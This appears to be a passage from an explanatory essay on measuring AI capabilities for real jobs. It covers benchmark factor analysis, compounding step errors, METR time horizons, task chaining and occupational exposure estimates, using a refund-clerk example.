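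The ranking was stable largely because workers gave similar answers about very different activities. They gave the most points to planning, factual memory, working memory, language and knowing procedures for almost every activity. The survey would therefore have been little help in choosing among these six systems, since the two ranked highest had also answered the most items correctly. The scores may be more useful for choosing where to try AI first. Researching, administration and data analysis were the best candidates when Prunty and colleagues combined suitability with how important each activity was to the workers.

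Even then, the scores don't show whether a system would succeed, because workers rated how important each skill is, not what level of it the work requires. Suppose two activities depend entirely on language, so workers give it all 100 points in both. One requires level 2 and the other level 5. A system at level 4 gets the same suitability score for both. But its margins are 2 and −1, so with *α* = 0 it has an 88% chance of success on the first and a 27% chance on the second. Prunty and colleagues state that their scores are comparative and aren't probabilities of success, and they recommend using them to decide what to pilot.

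Workers also rarely chose object permanence, perhaps because people use it without noticing. Most of the systems lacked this skill more than any other, so the survey gave very little weight to what may be their worst weakness. But Prunty and colleagues tested the systems without the software a company would normally build around them. A program that tracks every open order could make up for poor object permanence.

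### How many skills are there?

Both of these teams measured skills they had listed in advance. Other researchers use factor analysis to try to discover the skills from the results. They start with a table of scores, with a row for each system and a column for each test. If the systems that do well on one test also tend to do well on another, a single underlying factor may account for both. A test's loading is the strength of its connection to a factor. With only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72. When one factor can't reproduce the correlations between the tests, the researcher adds another.

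In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) describes several attempts to do this with language models and adds a new one. The earlier attempts include work by Burnell and colleagues (2023), Ilić and Gignac (2024), and Maimon and colleagues (2026).

| Researchers | Systems | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |
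| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |

Burnell and colleagues called their three factors reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Kearns (2026) used another public leaderboard and also found that one factor dominated. It accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared, and it correlated with model size.

Zhu's data came from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, and included twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations (one model can appear several times with different settings). Zhu ran the factor analysis on only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

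The number of factors found in the same scores depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding them. Every factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation in the scores it accounts for, in units of one test's variation. If all twelve tests had the same correlation *r* with each other, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 11*r*. In Zhu's data the average correlation was about 0.79, which would give 9.7, and the actual figure was 9.53. The second eigenvalue was 0.91. One common rule keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and a stricter one keeps those with eigenvalues above nearly all the corresponding ones from random data of the same size (here the thresholds are 1.79 for the first factor and 1.57 for the second). Both rules give one factor, but a third, which balances better fit against the number of factors, gives four.

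The count also depends on which systems and tests the researcher includes. The ADeLe Team notes that if nearly all the models have a skill, or nearly all lack it, the skill can't explain differences between them and won't appear as a factor. For example, if every model on a leaderboard can read English, there will be no factor for reading English, although a model that couldn't read it would fail almost everything. Skills that no test covers can't appear either. Zhu left out the only benchmark that combined pictures and text because including it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66, so the analysis couldn't have found a separate visual skill, even though many models have severe problems with pictures.

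A single factor can also appear when separate skills improve over the same period. Shoe size and vocabulary, for example, rise together among children because both increase with age. Newer AI models tend to be better at everything, and Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the dominant factor. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, which fell to 59.6% after Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date. The 95% interval for the fall, from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, is too wide to show how much of the factor's dominance is due to time. Release date also reflects real progress in training methods and data, so adjusting for it may remove some real differences in skill.

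Language models can have very uneven strengths even if factor analysis finds only one to three underlying skills, though the ADeLe Team considers this inconsistent. Factor analysis uses only the differences between systems. Suppose three systems have language levels of 5, 6 and 7, and object permanence levels of 1, 2 and 3. The two skills are perfectly correlated, so a researcher would find one factor, yet each system is four levels better at language than at object permanence. Prunty and colleagues found something like this in their six systems, which mostly had similar strengths and weaknesses but differed in overall level. A single factor can therefore be enough to rank systems without showing which jobs they can do.

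### Two tests that disagree

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid or practical work. They include GDPval, a test of professional tasks, and one in which an AI agent must complete banking procedures. If these benchmarks measure something that academic tests don't, a company choosing a system should look at them separately. Zhu tested whether they do in two ways, and set the criteria before seeing the data.

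In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the four work benchmarks formed their own factor after adjusting for release date. They didn't, because the rule Zhu had chosen in advance kept only one factor for all twelve benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four work benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. But a test of broad knowledge and a set of hard programming tasks also loaded heavily on it, so "skill at paid work" would be a doubtful name for it.

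For the predictive test, Zhu held out each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. Squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on scores with a variance of 1. Three factors therefore predicted the scores slightly better than one overall average, even though the structural test had found only one factor.

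These results are compatible because the structural test counts a second factor only if it accounts for more variation than chance would produce, while even a little extra information can improve a prediction. Three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better, so the improvement wasn't specific to work. It held only for linear models. When Zhu used methods based on decision trees, three factors predicted worse than the average on all four work benchmarks. The tree methods were less accurate in general, perhaps because 96 configurations are too few for them, but the analysis plan hadn't specified which method to use.

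A general index is a strong starting point for comparing systems, and a measure of a proposed skill should predict performance better than the index does. If a measure of "judgement" is no better than systems' average score on everything else at predicting how well they settle open refund cases, the assessor has no evidence that judgement is a separate skill in those systems.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

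A benchmark is usually named after a skill, and its construct validity is how well it measures that skill. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. According to Zhu's summary, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. An assessor who picks a benchmark by its name therefore has a roughly even chance of picking one whose developers gave no evidence that it measures that skill.

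The ADeLe Team used its demand ratings to check 14 benchmarks. For each one, it listed the skills and areas of knowledge that the designers claimed to measure and those that the items did measure, then calculated the share that appeared on both lists. The best result was 40%, for a science benchmark called SciBench, and nine of the 14 got zero. The check is strict because it requires a minimum number of items at every level of demand, so a set of uniformly hard logic problems would fall short as a measure of logical reasoning. The results also depend on the rubrics being right. But the check shows how a benchmark can fail to measure what its designers intended, either by testing too narrow a range of the skill or by also demanding other skills.

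The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl argued in 1955 that no single comparison can establish what a test measures when there is no perfect measure of the skill to compare it with. A skill such as tact gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations to other things, which they called a nomological network. Evidence that a test measures tact comes from checking those predictions. For the refund clerk's replies, the network might include these:

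- Systems that score well on the test also do well on a different kind of test of tact, such as choosing the kinder of two replies.
- The scores have a weaker relation to tests of arithmetic than to other tests of tact.
- They predict customers' reactions better than a general index of the systems' performance does.
- They matter more for replies that refuse a refund than for replies that grant one.

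A system could pass the first check just because it is good at most tests, so the second and third are necessary. A pass on the fourth is harder to explain by general strength or memorised answers, because that check relies on predicting where tact should and shouldn't matter.

If one of these predictions fails, the assessor has to work out why. Suppose systems with high tact scores get as many complaints as the others. The test may be measuring polite wording rather than tact. Or the test may be sound and the prediction wrong, because customers complain about not getting their money however tactful the reply is. To find out which, the assessor could compare complaints only among customers whose refunds the shop refused for the same reason.

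Existing work on AI covers only parts of such a network. Zhou and colleagues connect demand levels to success on unseen test items, and Zhu connects benchmarks on one leaderboard to each other. Prunty and colleagues connect skills to workers' opinions about their jobs, but not to how well any AI system did those jobs. They say that checking the profiles against results from real use is the only way to learn where descriptions of human skills stop applying to AI.

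## Whether success on each step adds up to success on the whole

The four-step method ends with the rule that a system can do a job if it has every skill the job needs. Suppose an assessor has done the earlier steps well. The list of refund tasks is complete, each task type is uniform, and one identified system has taken a sound test of each of the seven skills and scored 95% on every one. Most people would say this system has all seven skills, but the scores don't show how often it would get a whole refund right.

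### Seven steps at 95%

If the system's errors at different steps are independent, it gets all seven steps right with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%. But the errors may not be independent. Imagine 100 requests that each need all seven steps, and suppose the system fails on five of them at every step. If the same five requests cause the trouble each time, perhaps because the customers wrote in a language the system reads badly, the other 95 come out right. If no request causes trouble at more than one step, the system spoils 7 × 5 = 35 requests, and only 65 come out right. In general, if *p*ₖ is the success rate at step *k*, the success rate *P* for the whole satisfies

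1 − ∑ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) ≤ *P* ≤ the smallest *p*ₖ.

The range of possible success rates for a whole job widens as the job gets longer. If an AI has a 95% success rate on each of 20 steps, and its errors are independent, it will get all 20 right about 36% of the time. Without knowing how the errors are related, we can only say that the rate is somewhere between 0% and 95%.

An assessor can find where a system falls in the range by running all seven tests on the same requests and recording which requests fail at which steps. This isn't possible when the evidence for each skill comes from a different benchmark, because then no two steps are tested on the same requests. Assuming independence is fairly pessimistic for the refund, since 70% is close to the bottom of the range. A shop that assumes independence and wants 95% of its refunds to be right should require about 99.3% accuracy at each step.

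### Passing errors on and catching them

The 65% is a floor only if each step receives the same kind of input in use as it did in its test. If the search returns the wrong order, the later steps go wrong too, but that refund is already counted among the search's five failures. The success rate can fall below 65% when a step's output passes its own test but differs from the inputs used to test a later step. Suppose the system always shows the right order when its search succeeds, but in one case in five the dates have the month first. These results pass the search test because the order is correct, but policy-checking was tested only on dates with the day first. If the system gets 95% of policy checks right with familiar dates and 50% with unfamiliar ones, its success rate on this step in use is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%. If errors are otherwise independent, it then handles 0.95⁶ × 0.86,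 or 63%, of refunds correctly, although no test score has changed.

An error in one refund may also affect later refunds in the same session, and an assessor who runs each test in a new session won't see this effect.

But a worker who notices a mistake can often fix it. Suppose the system catches 80% of its errors and retries those steps once, with the usual 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and seven independent steps all succeed about 92% of the time. The gain depends on what happens after the system catches an error.

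| What happens to errors | Refunds handled correctly |
|---|---|
| The system catches none | 70% |
| It catches 80%, and a retry succeeds 95% of the time | 92% |
| The same, but it can't take back a wrong payment | 88% |
| It catches 80%, but a retry succeeds only half the time | 81% |

The last row may be the most realistic for some steps, because a system that misread the policy once may well misread it again. None of the seven skill tests measures how often the system catches its own errors, since each test ends when the system gives its answer. Two systems with identical step scores could therefore differ by more than 20 points in their success rate on the full refund.

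### Easy steps with the plan supplied

To find out how much of this happens in real systems, researchers have to separate carrying out steps from deciding what the steps are. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this by giving a language model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan, because the researchers chose the words, or to know the numbers beforehand, because the dictionary was in the prompt.

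Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model that was right 99% of the time on every turn would have made no mistakes in 86% of attempts over the same 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although their first-turn scores were almost the same.

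Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total, so the fall wasn't just due to errors carried forward. The growing length of the conversation might lower accuracy, or the model's earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

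Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with over 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. When the researchers put more errors into the history, accuracy at the same turn fell for large and small models alike, an effect they call self-conditioning. Testing these models on clean inputs therefore overstates their performance in use, where the history can contain mistakes.

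Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learnt to reason before each answer. These "thinking" models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason first, but telling them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. A company could therefore reduce this kind of error by changing the system's input, without improving its skill at any step.

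In a last experiment, the researchers measured the most words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, none of the large models tested got beyond six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These models date from 2025, but the comparison shows how little a test of single steps can reveal. If errors were independent, 80% accuracy over 120 steps would require a success rate of about 99.8% per step, and over 2,176 steps about 99.99%. An assessor who gave Gemini 300 separate additions would see no errors more than half the time, and might conclude that it was as good as GPT-5.

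The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable when the success rate per step is already high. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps a system can complete with probability *s* is ln *s* / ln *p*. At 99% per step, a system has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. The system can therefore finish jobs about ten times as long after a gain of less than one percentage point, which may look like stagnation on a benchmark.

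Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real work differs from their task. There is only one correct way to keep a running total, and they counted any mistake as failure, even if the model noticed and corrected it. They also report self-conditioning in agents on more realistic tests, including simulated housework and shopping. An AI probably needs to be able to add up numbers for hours to do long jobs, but that ability is far from enough.

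### The half-life model

The number of steps in most real jobs isn't known, so researchers often measure a job's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses this measure to calculate a time horizon. A system's 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

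Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a system has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work a person would need. The chance of success then halves with every fixed addition to the task's length, just as the amount of a radioactive substance halves over a fixed period. If *h* is this half-life, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

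*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This relationship would hold if a task were a long series of subtasks that must all succeed, with independent errors and no recovery. The refund calculation makes the same assumptions. At 95% per step, the chance of success halves about every 13.5 steps.

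Under the model, the 50% horizon is the half-life, and the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times as long for every system. The table compares this prediction with pairs of horizons that METR has measured. Ord discusses the first pair. The second comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The third comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), with the 80% figure worked back from an adjusted value there.

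| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon under the half-life model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 3 h 51 min |

The first pair is close enough to the prediction that Ord attributed the difference to noise. More generally, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. The two newer systems are much further from the prediction. They can sometimes do very long tasks, but they become unreliable on much shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would imply.

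Each pair of horizons is uncertain. According to the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR's 95% interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter on the post pointed out that the model had completed about half of the tasks lasting 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2 to 4 hours. The small number of tasks makes such a reversal less surprising. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours. In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow and so lowered 80% horizons, but the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from after the correction.

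### Why the 80% horizons are so short

Part of the mismatch may come from how METR calculates the horizons. It doesn't observe an 80% horizon directly. It fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is then *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), so the ratio depends entirely on the slope. A ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a slope of 1, and a ratio of 0.10 to a slope of about 0.6.

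This curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a system fails a few of them, those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR showed this by changing every result of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the system's record.

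The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Because of this noise, some tasks listed as short are actually long, and failures on them lower the 80% horizon.

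METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. Under four different curves, the corrected 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 7 to 8 hours, and the 80% horizon was between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes. The ratios were 0.17 to 0.20. METR warns against relying heavily on these numbers because this kind of extrapolation is very uncertain. If they are roughly right, noise explains a good part of the gap, but the corrected ratio is still well below 0.32.

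Another explanation is that systems become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*), where *λ* is a length of time. This curve is often used to study how long machines or patients survive. The risk of failure is constant when *κ* is 1, as in Ord's model, and declines over time when *κ* is below 1. Every AI model had a *κ* below 1, with leading systems between 0.6 and 0.9, and people were at about 0.37. The predicted ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.322^(1/*κ*), which is 0.15 when *κ* is 0.6.

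This analysis changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably don't have a constant half-life. Claude Opus 4.5 still puzzled him, because the large gap between its horizons had led him to expect an unusually low *κ*, but the estimate was similar to those for other systems.

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and METR's curve for seven others. The two curves give similar answers for success rates between 20% and 80%, but Ord notes that the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time is only a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. A shop that can tolerate one bad refund in a hundred therefore can't rely on either curve.

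### Differences between tasks

The risk of failure can appear to fall as tasks get longer even when it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, which noted that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for a system, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Averaged over both kinds, the 50% horizon is 97 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. As tasks get longer, the system fails so many of the hard ones that most of its remaining successes come from the easy ones, so the overall risk appears to fall.

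Real tasks vary like this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts would all have succeeded or all have failed on only about 3% of tasks.

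Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of METR's form with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk of failure. Even a perfectly measured curve of this kind therefore couldn't show that the risk declines within a task. The two Opus systems have slopes well below 1, so their short 80% horizons may mean only that the tasks differ in difficulty.

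Repeated attempts at the same task can help test whether the risk of failure stays constant during the task. If the risk per minute is a constant *r*, one attempt at a task of length *t* succeeds with probability exp(−*rt*), and two independent attempts both succeed with probability exp(−2*rt*), which is also the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. These last two probabilities remain equal after averaging over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. So if every task has a constant risk, the share of one-hour tasks that a system completes on both of two attempts should equal its success rate on two-hour tasks. That share should match the success rate on tasks longer than two hours if the risk declines during a task, and on tasks shorter than two hours if it rises.

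Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a declining risk for any model. In the older data, the results pointed to a rising risk for all five leading models. In the newer data, nine of ten leading models showed a rising risk in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

The test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are harder in other ways, the apparent rise in risk may reflect those differences rather than anything that happens during an attempt. Self-conditioning would make the risk rise, but reasoning removed that effect in the adding task, and the five models include o3 and GPT-5, which reason before they answer. Zhao also says that AI tools did much of the mathematical derivation, which he then checked, so independent confirmation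 would help. A direct experiment would give systems the first quarter, half and whole of the same task, several times each.

It matters to users of a system whether the risk changes within tasks or differs between them. If failures are spread evenly, the shop has to check everything. If the system always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, the shop can learn which tasks the system can do and hand over only those. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled this variation. According to Zhao, Moss found that the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it describes a task of typical difficulty or an average over all tasks. A statistician who works with METR agreed, in a comment on the post, that the average is the right one to report. The average is also the relevant figure for an employer who can't tell the easy tasks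 from the hard ones in advance.

### Skills that belong to no single step

In the adding task, the models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. Doing both over many turns also required keeping a running total, which neither test measures. The refund also requires carrying information from one step to a later one. If the customer mentions in her first message that she would accept a credit note, the system has to use this information four steps later, when it decides what to pay. It could pass the tests for reading requests and issuing payments and still refund her card by default.

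METR tries to count a task as long only if its later steps depend on earlier ones. It treats solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like fixing a complicated program, where each repair reveals another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A high score on short tasks is weak evidence that a system can do such work, even if it could make each repair on its own.

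Kwa and colleagues read records of failed attempts by an older and a newer system and found that the newer one adapted to its mistakes much better, while the older one tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled when they got no feedback on whether they were succeeding, or had to look for information they hadn't been given. Both situations are common in jobs but rare in skill tests, where the question contains the information the system needs and someone else marks the answer.

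An assessor can measure how much a system depends on the list of steps by giving it the same refunds under two conditions. In one, the instructions set out all seven steps. In the other, the system gets only the customer's message, the shop's policy and access to its software. If it handles 70% of refunds correctly with the list and 50% without, deciding what to do next accounts for the 20-point difference. In a third condition, the assessor could secretly introduce a wrong order at the second step to test whether the system detects the error. These trials use the same refunds and software, so they take little more work than testing the whole refund once.

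### Handing neighbouring steps to AI together

Employers can also choose where people check the work, which affects both the cost of errors and which steps it makes sense to give to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this choice and gives the example of a data scientist who (1) defines a business question, (2) finds the data, (3) analyses them, (4) drafts a report and (5) presents the findings. She could do steps 1 and 5 herself and give steps 2 to 4 to AI, which would use its results from each step in the next. She would check only the draft report. The paper calls such a block of steps a chain.

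Checking the report takes the same effort whether AI did two of the steps or three. But a longer chain is more likely to fail, and then she has to ask and check again. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking a report takes her 20 minutes and that AI gets steps 3 and 4 both right on 80% of tries. She needs 1.25 tries on average, so she spends an average of 25 minutes checking. Finding the data herself takes 15 minutes, and checking data that AI found takes her just as long. AI finds the right data 90% of the time.

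| Arrangement | Her expected time |
|---|---|
| She finds the data; AI does steps 3 and 4 | 15 + 25 = 40 min |
| AI finds the data and she checks them; AI then does steps 3 and 4 | 17 + 25 = 42 min |
| AI does steps 2 to 4 and she checks only the report | 20 / (0.8 × 0.9) = 28 min |

If finding the data were the only step, she should do it herself, because doing it is slightly quicker than checking it. But when it is part of a chain, these figures imply that AI should do it as long as it finds the right data on at least 63% of tries. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the usual economic reasoning, under which each step goes to whoever is relatively better at it, can fail once AI does several steps in a row. An assessor who compares AI with people one step at a time may therefore divide the work wrongly, even with perfect measurements of every step.

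The saving depends on whether she can detect bad data by reading the report. If half of the reports based on wrong data look fine to her, about one in 19 of the reports she accepts is wrong, even when the right data is found 90% of the time. When it is found 63% of the time, nearly one in four is wrong. Checking the refund reply has the same weakness, because a polite and well-reasoned reply about the wrong order looks just like one about the right order. To catch the error, the clerk has to open the order, which repeats some of the work that the chain was supposed to save.

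The order of steps matters because AI can do a chain of steps with a single check at the end only if the steps are consecutive. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can have AI prepare background research, slides and examples together, then check the result once. A tutor needs the same kinds of material at different moments between questions to the student, so AI saves less time even if it is equally good at producing the material.

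In the refund example, suppose AI is good at everything except judging the open case and writing the reply. In the order of the original table, AI does tasks 1 to 3, the clerk judges the case, AI pays, the clerk writes the reply and AI writes the file note. The clerk then has three pieces of AI work to check. But the note can come before the reply, so the shop could have AI pay and write the note together, leaving the clerk two pieces to check with no change in AI's skills. O*NET's task file doesn't record the order of tasks, so nobody could tell from the file alone that this reordering would reduce the number of checks.

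Demirer and colleagues studied how the order of tasks in American occupations relates to which ones AI carries out. They combined O*NET tasks, people's ratings of which ones AI could help with, and Anthropic's data on which ones AI was carrying out. A language model put each occupation's tasks in order. The tasks that AI carried out tended to come in unbroken runs. Among occupations with the same share of tasks rated suitable for AI, AI did less of the work where those tasks were more scattered. When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring ones.

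The third result is the most informative because it compares similar tasks in different surroundings. But workers in some occupations may simply use AI more for everything. The order of tasks is also a language model's guess at how the work usually goes, and the model may have placed tasks next to each other because they sounded alike.

The model also implies that better AI won't always change how people work. A firm may keep the same arrangement for years while AI's success rate on a step rises, then reorganise several jobs at once when a longer chain becomes cheaper. In the data scientist's case, nothing would change if AI's success rate at finding data rose from 40% to 60%, but at 65% she would no longer do any of that step.

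## Estimating what AI can do from rated task lists

To estimate how much of the labour market AI could affect, economists usually have people or language models read each occupation's O*NET tasks and judge whether AI could do each one or speed it up. They then combine the ratings into an exposure score. This shortens the four-step method, because the rater judges each task from a one-sentence description, usually without naming a skill or looking at a test result.

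### How an exposure score works

Suppose task *i* has a rating *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The occupation's score is ∑ᵢ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. A researcher can weight all tasks equally, give O*NET's core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, or weight each task by the estimated time workers spend on it. Many studies then count the workers in occupations that score above a chosen threshold.

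A hypothetical returns clerk has five tasks. Each task gets a rating of 1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, *c* if AI could do this only with extra software, and 0 if AI couldn't do it at all. The researcher chooses how much credit *c* represents.

| Task | Could AI halve the time? | O*NET label | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer written questions | Yes, a chatbot alone | Core | 25% |
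| Decide refund requests | Only with software linked to the shop's records | Core | 20% |
| Inspect returned goods | No | Core | 20% |
| Serve customers at the counter | No | Core | 30% |
| Write the weekly report | Yes, a chatbot alone | Supplemental | 5% |

These ratings give nine different scores, depending on the weights and the credit.

| Weights | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
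| Equal | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Core tasks count double | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Share of time | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

All nine scores are for the same clerk's work and the same AI abilities. Four of them count as exposed if the score must be at least 0.5, two if it must exceed 0.5, and seven if the threshold is 0.4.

None of the nine scores means that AI can do the clerk's job, because two tasks that take half her time are rated 0. The score also differs from the share of her time that AI would save. With time weights and *c* = 0.5, her score is 0.40, but a chatbot that halves the time she spends on questions and reports would save 15% of her hours, and new refund software might save another 10%.

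### Why one estimate was 47% and another 9%

In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70%. With other machine-learning researchers, they judged whether machines could do the work of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from O*NET ratings of features such as dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, in *Revisiting the risk of automation* (2017), put the share of jobs at high risk at about 9%.

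Most of the gap comes from whether a study assigns probabilities to occupations or to individual workers. Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability. Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers reported what they did, so two people with the same job title could have different probabilities. Suppose 300 of 1,000 clerks have a probability of 95% and the other 700 have 66%. The average is about 75%, so an occupation-level study counts all 1,000 as high risk, while a worker-level study counts 300. When Arntz and colleagues ignored differences within occupations, their figure was 38%.

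Arntz and colleagues used Frey and Osborne's probabilities to estimate how a worker's tasks relate to risk, so their lower figure isn't an independent judgement of what machines can do. Any error in the original judgements about machines would affect both estimates.

Neither figure is a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation. The economist Luis Garicano points out in *The task is not the job*, an essay in Silicon Continent, that the United States still has 1.6 million of them, and that official projections show the occupation growing by 5% through 2034. The same projections show a 6% fall for bookkeeping and accounting clerks. The accountants' continued employment is good evidence against reading 94% as their chance of losing their jobs, but weaker evidence about whether software could do their tasks, because employers may have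 other reasons to keep them.

### The 2023 ratings that later studies reuse

The most influential ratings for language models come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4. People and GPT-4 rated work described in O*NET, using a rubric like the one for the returns clerk. They rated tasks as directly exposed if a language model alone was enough, and put tasks that needed additional software in a separate class.

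An early version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19% could have at least half affected. A language model alone could significantly speed up about 15% of all tasks, and adding software raised the share to between 47% and 56%. In the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to existing language and coding abilities. Up to 49% had half or more exposed when other generative models and complementary software were included. The later published version gives similar figures, 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs.

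Most of the headline exposure therefore depended on software around the model. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) calculated how much exposure estimates change with the credit given for such software. They compared GPT-4's 2023 ratings with new ones from seven open-weight models, which also received news and research passages, facts about the workplace, and instructions to split each task into parts. The table gives the number of American workers, out of about 131 million, in occupations with a score above 0.5.

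| Credit for exposure that needs more software or vision | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | New ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

Changing this number moves the older count from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. It also determines whether the new ratings show more or fewer exposed workers than the old ones. Mouchel and colleagues consider the credit a value judgement that no data can settle. The choice is easier for a narrower question, such as what a named system can do for a shop today, because the connecting software either exists or doesn't. Half credit makes more sense for describing a technology's potential.

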